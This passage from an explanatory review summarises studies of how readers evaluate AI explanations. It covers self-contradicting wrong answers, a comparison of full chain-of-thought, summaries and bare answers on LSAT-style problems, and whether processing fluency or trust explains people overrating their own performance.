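Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Another explanation claimed that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third claimed that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, but then mentioned echidnas as another.

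People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't, so contradictions seem to help readers reject wrong answers. The 69.7% is also close to the 73% acceptance rate for wrong answers with no explanation, averaged over the versions with and without sources. The contradictions may therefore have roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of explaining.

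But the comparison is weak evidence, because the researchers didn't choose which explanations contained contradictions. The 83.3% and 69.7% figures come from different questions, and people may have known more about the three topics with contradictions.

About seven readers in ten accepted the answer, even though each of these explanations contained enough information to reject it. That overall rate is more striking than the difference in rates. Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions, since the explanations were under 180 words and needed no special knowledge. Participants spent about a minute on each question, more than OpenAI's contractors had. Some may have noticed the conflict and trusted the stated answer over the figures, but the results don't distinguish them from people who missed it.

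### Showing all the reasoning, a summary or none

A longer explanation might persuade readers more than a short one, or it might give them more chances to catch a mistake. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) compared three amounts of reasoning. Its 559 participants each solved ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, with help from an AI chat. One group saw only the AI's answer. Another saw the full chain of thought, then had to press a button to see the answer. The third saw a short summary of the reasoning together with the answer. The AI got five of the ten problems right in every group, and the paper mentions no time limit.

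After the last problem, people estimated how many they had solved correctly. The researchers had promised a small bonus for an accurate estimate.

| What people saw | Score out of 10 | Own estimate | Overrating | Trust in the AI (1–5) | Average session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 | 3.61 | 43 minutes |
| Full reasoning | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 | 3.80 | 51 minutes |
| Summary | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 | 3.83 | 59 minutes |

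People with the full reasoning solved 0.7 fewer problems than those with only the answer, a gap of about half a standard deviation. They did not realize they were doing worse, and they overrated themselves most because their estimates of their own performance were the same as the answer-only group's.

None of the three versions helped people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. On a confidence scale from 0 to 100, they rated their right answers only about 5 to 7 points higher than their wrong ones, and the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance.

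The comparison between full reasoning and the other two conditions has a serious problem. GPT-5 produced the answers and summaries, but its full chain of thought isn't available, so the researchers used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full version. They chose problems on which both models scored equally, but the models may write differently and make different kinds of mistakes. People in the full-reasoning group also had to read the reasoning before they could see the answer, while the summary group saw the summary and answer together. Fernandes and colleagues argue that reading first should have encouraged people to think for themselves, so the harm might be larger if the answer were visible from the start. But reading first could equally have led people to accept the model's mistakes before they had formed their own view.

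The comparison between the summary and the answer alone avoids this problem because GPT-5 produced both. Adding a summary raised trust but not scores.

The scores also combine the five problems that the AI got right with the five that it got wrong. The 0.7-point drop could therefore mean that false acceptance increased, or that people abandoned more right answers after struggling with long reasoning. Participants' comments somewhat favor the first explanation, since 35% of the full-reasoning group described taking their answers mainly from the AI, compared with 28% of the summary group. Only 21% of the full-reasoning group worked out their own answer before comparing it with the model's, compared with 29% of the summary group.

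### Does easy reading explain it?

Fernandes and colleagues explain the overrating with processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. Smooth, well-organised text is easy to follow, and readers may mistake that ease for understanding the problem or solving it well. On this account, people who read a coherent chain of thought don't do their own checking because they feel it has already been done. One participant in the full-reasoning group wrote that the model had guided them step by step and made them more confident in choosing the right answer.

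The researchers tested the idea with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable. They considered trust in the AI and "hedonic appeal", meaning how interesting, exciting and novel people found it. Both were higher for people who saw reasoning, but only hedonic appeal predicted overrating when the analysis included both.

This supports the fluency account only indirectly, because finding a chatbot exciting is not the same as finding its text easy to read. The questionnaire also had a scale for clarity, efficiency and ease of use, which seems closer to the idea, but the researchers left it out of this analysis. Hedonic appeal also accounts for only a fifth of the difference in overrating between full reasoning and the answer alone, about 0.07 standard deviations or roughly 0.14 of a problem. The analysis also can't rule out that people who believed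 they had done well might have rated the AI more kindly.

About 10% of the people shown the full reasoning described it as too long or confusing, and one asked the model to "dumb it down". If confidence depended only on how easy the text was to read, these readers should have become less sure of themselves, and a short summary should have inflated self-ratings at least as much as the full text. The summary group's self-ratings were slightly higher than the others', but the difference could be chance.

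A direct test would give people the same wrong solution in smooth and in awkward wording and compare how often they accept each version. The closest evidence in math comes from models, which got worse at judging solutions after Zhu and colleagues had another model rewrite the solutions in formal prose.

### Trust ratings and caught errors

Many of these results measure how people felt, which was a poor guide to how well they checked. Confident wording in the moral scenarios changed how often people reported errors but hardly changed their trust. In the LSAT study, summaries of the reasoning raised trust but hardly changed scores. Measuring only trust would have missed the effect in the moral scenarios and might have suggested a harm in the LSAT study that the scores don't show.

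The moral scenarios come closest to a test of error-spotting, but the main question was yes-or-no, so someone who disliked the verdict could answer yes without having found the planted flaw. None of the four studies reports how often readers located the error, so they can't show whether a confident tone makes readers miss the faulty step or only makes them less willing to object.

A confident tone might mislead readers less in mathematics than in moral questions, because they can redo a calculation but can't test a moral verdict that way. This protects them only if they do the calculation. The question about Brazil needed only a rough division of 213 by 430, yet people who saw explanations like that one mostly accepted the answer. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which superficial features of an explanation swayed people more when they had little time or little knowledge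 of the subject. By that reasoning, a confident tone would do more harm in a 45-second check than in these studies, where people could take a minute or longer.
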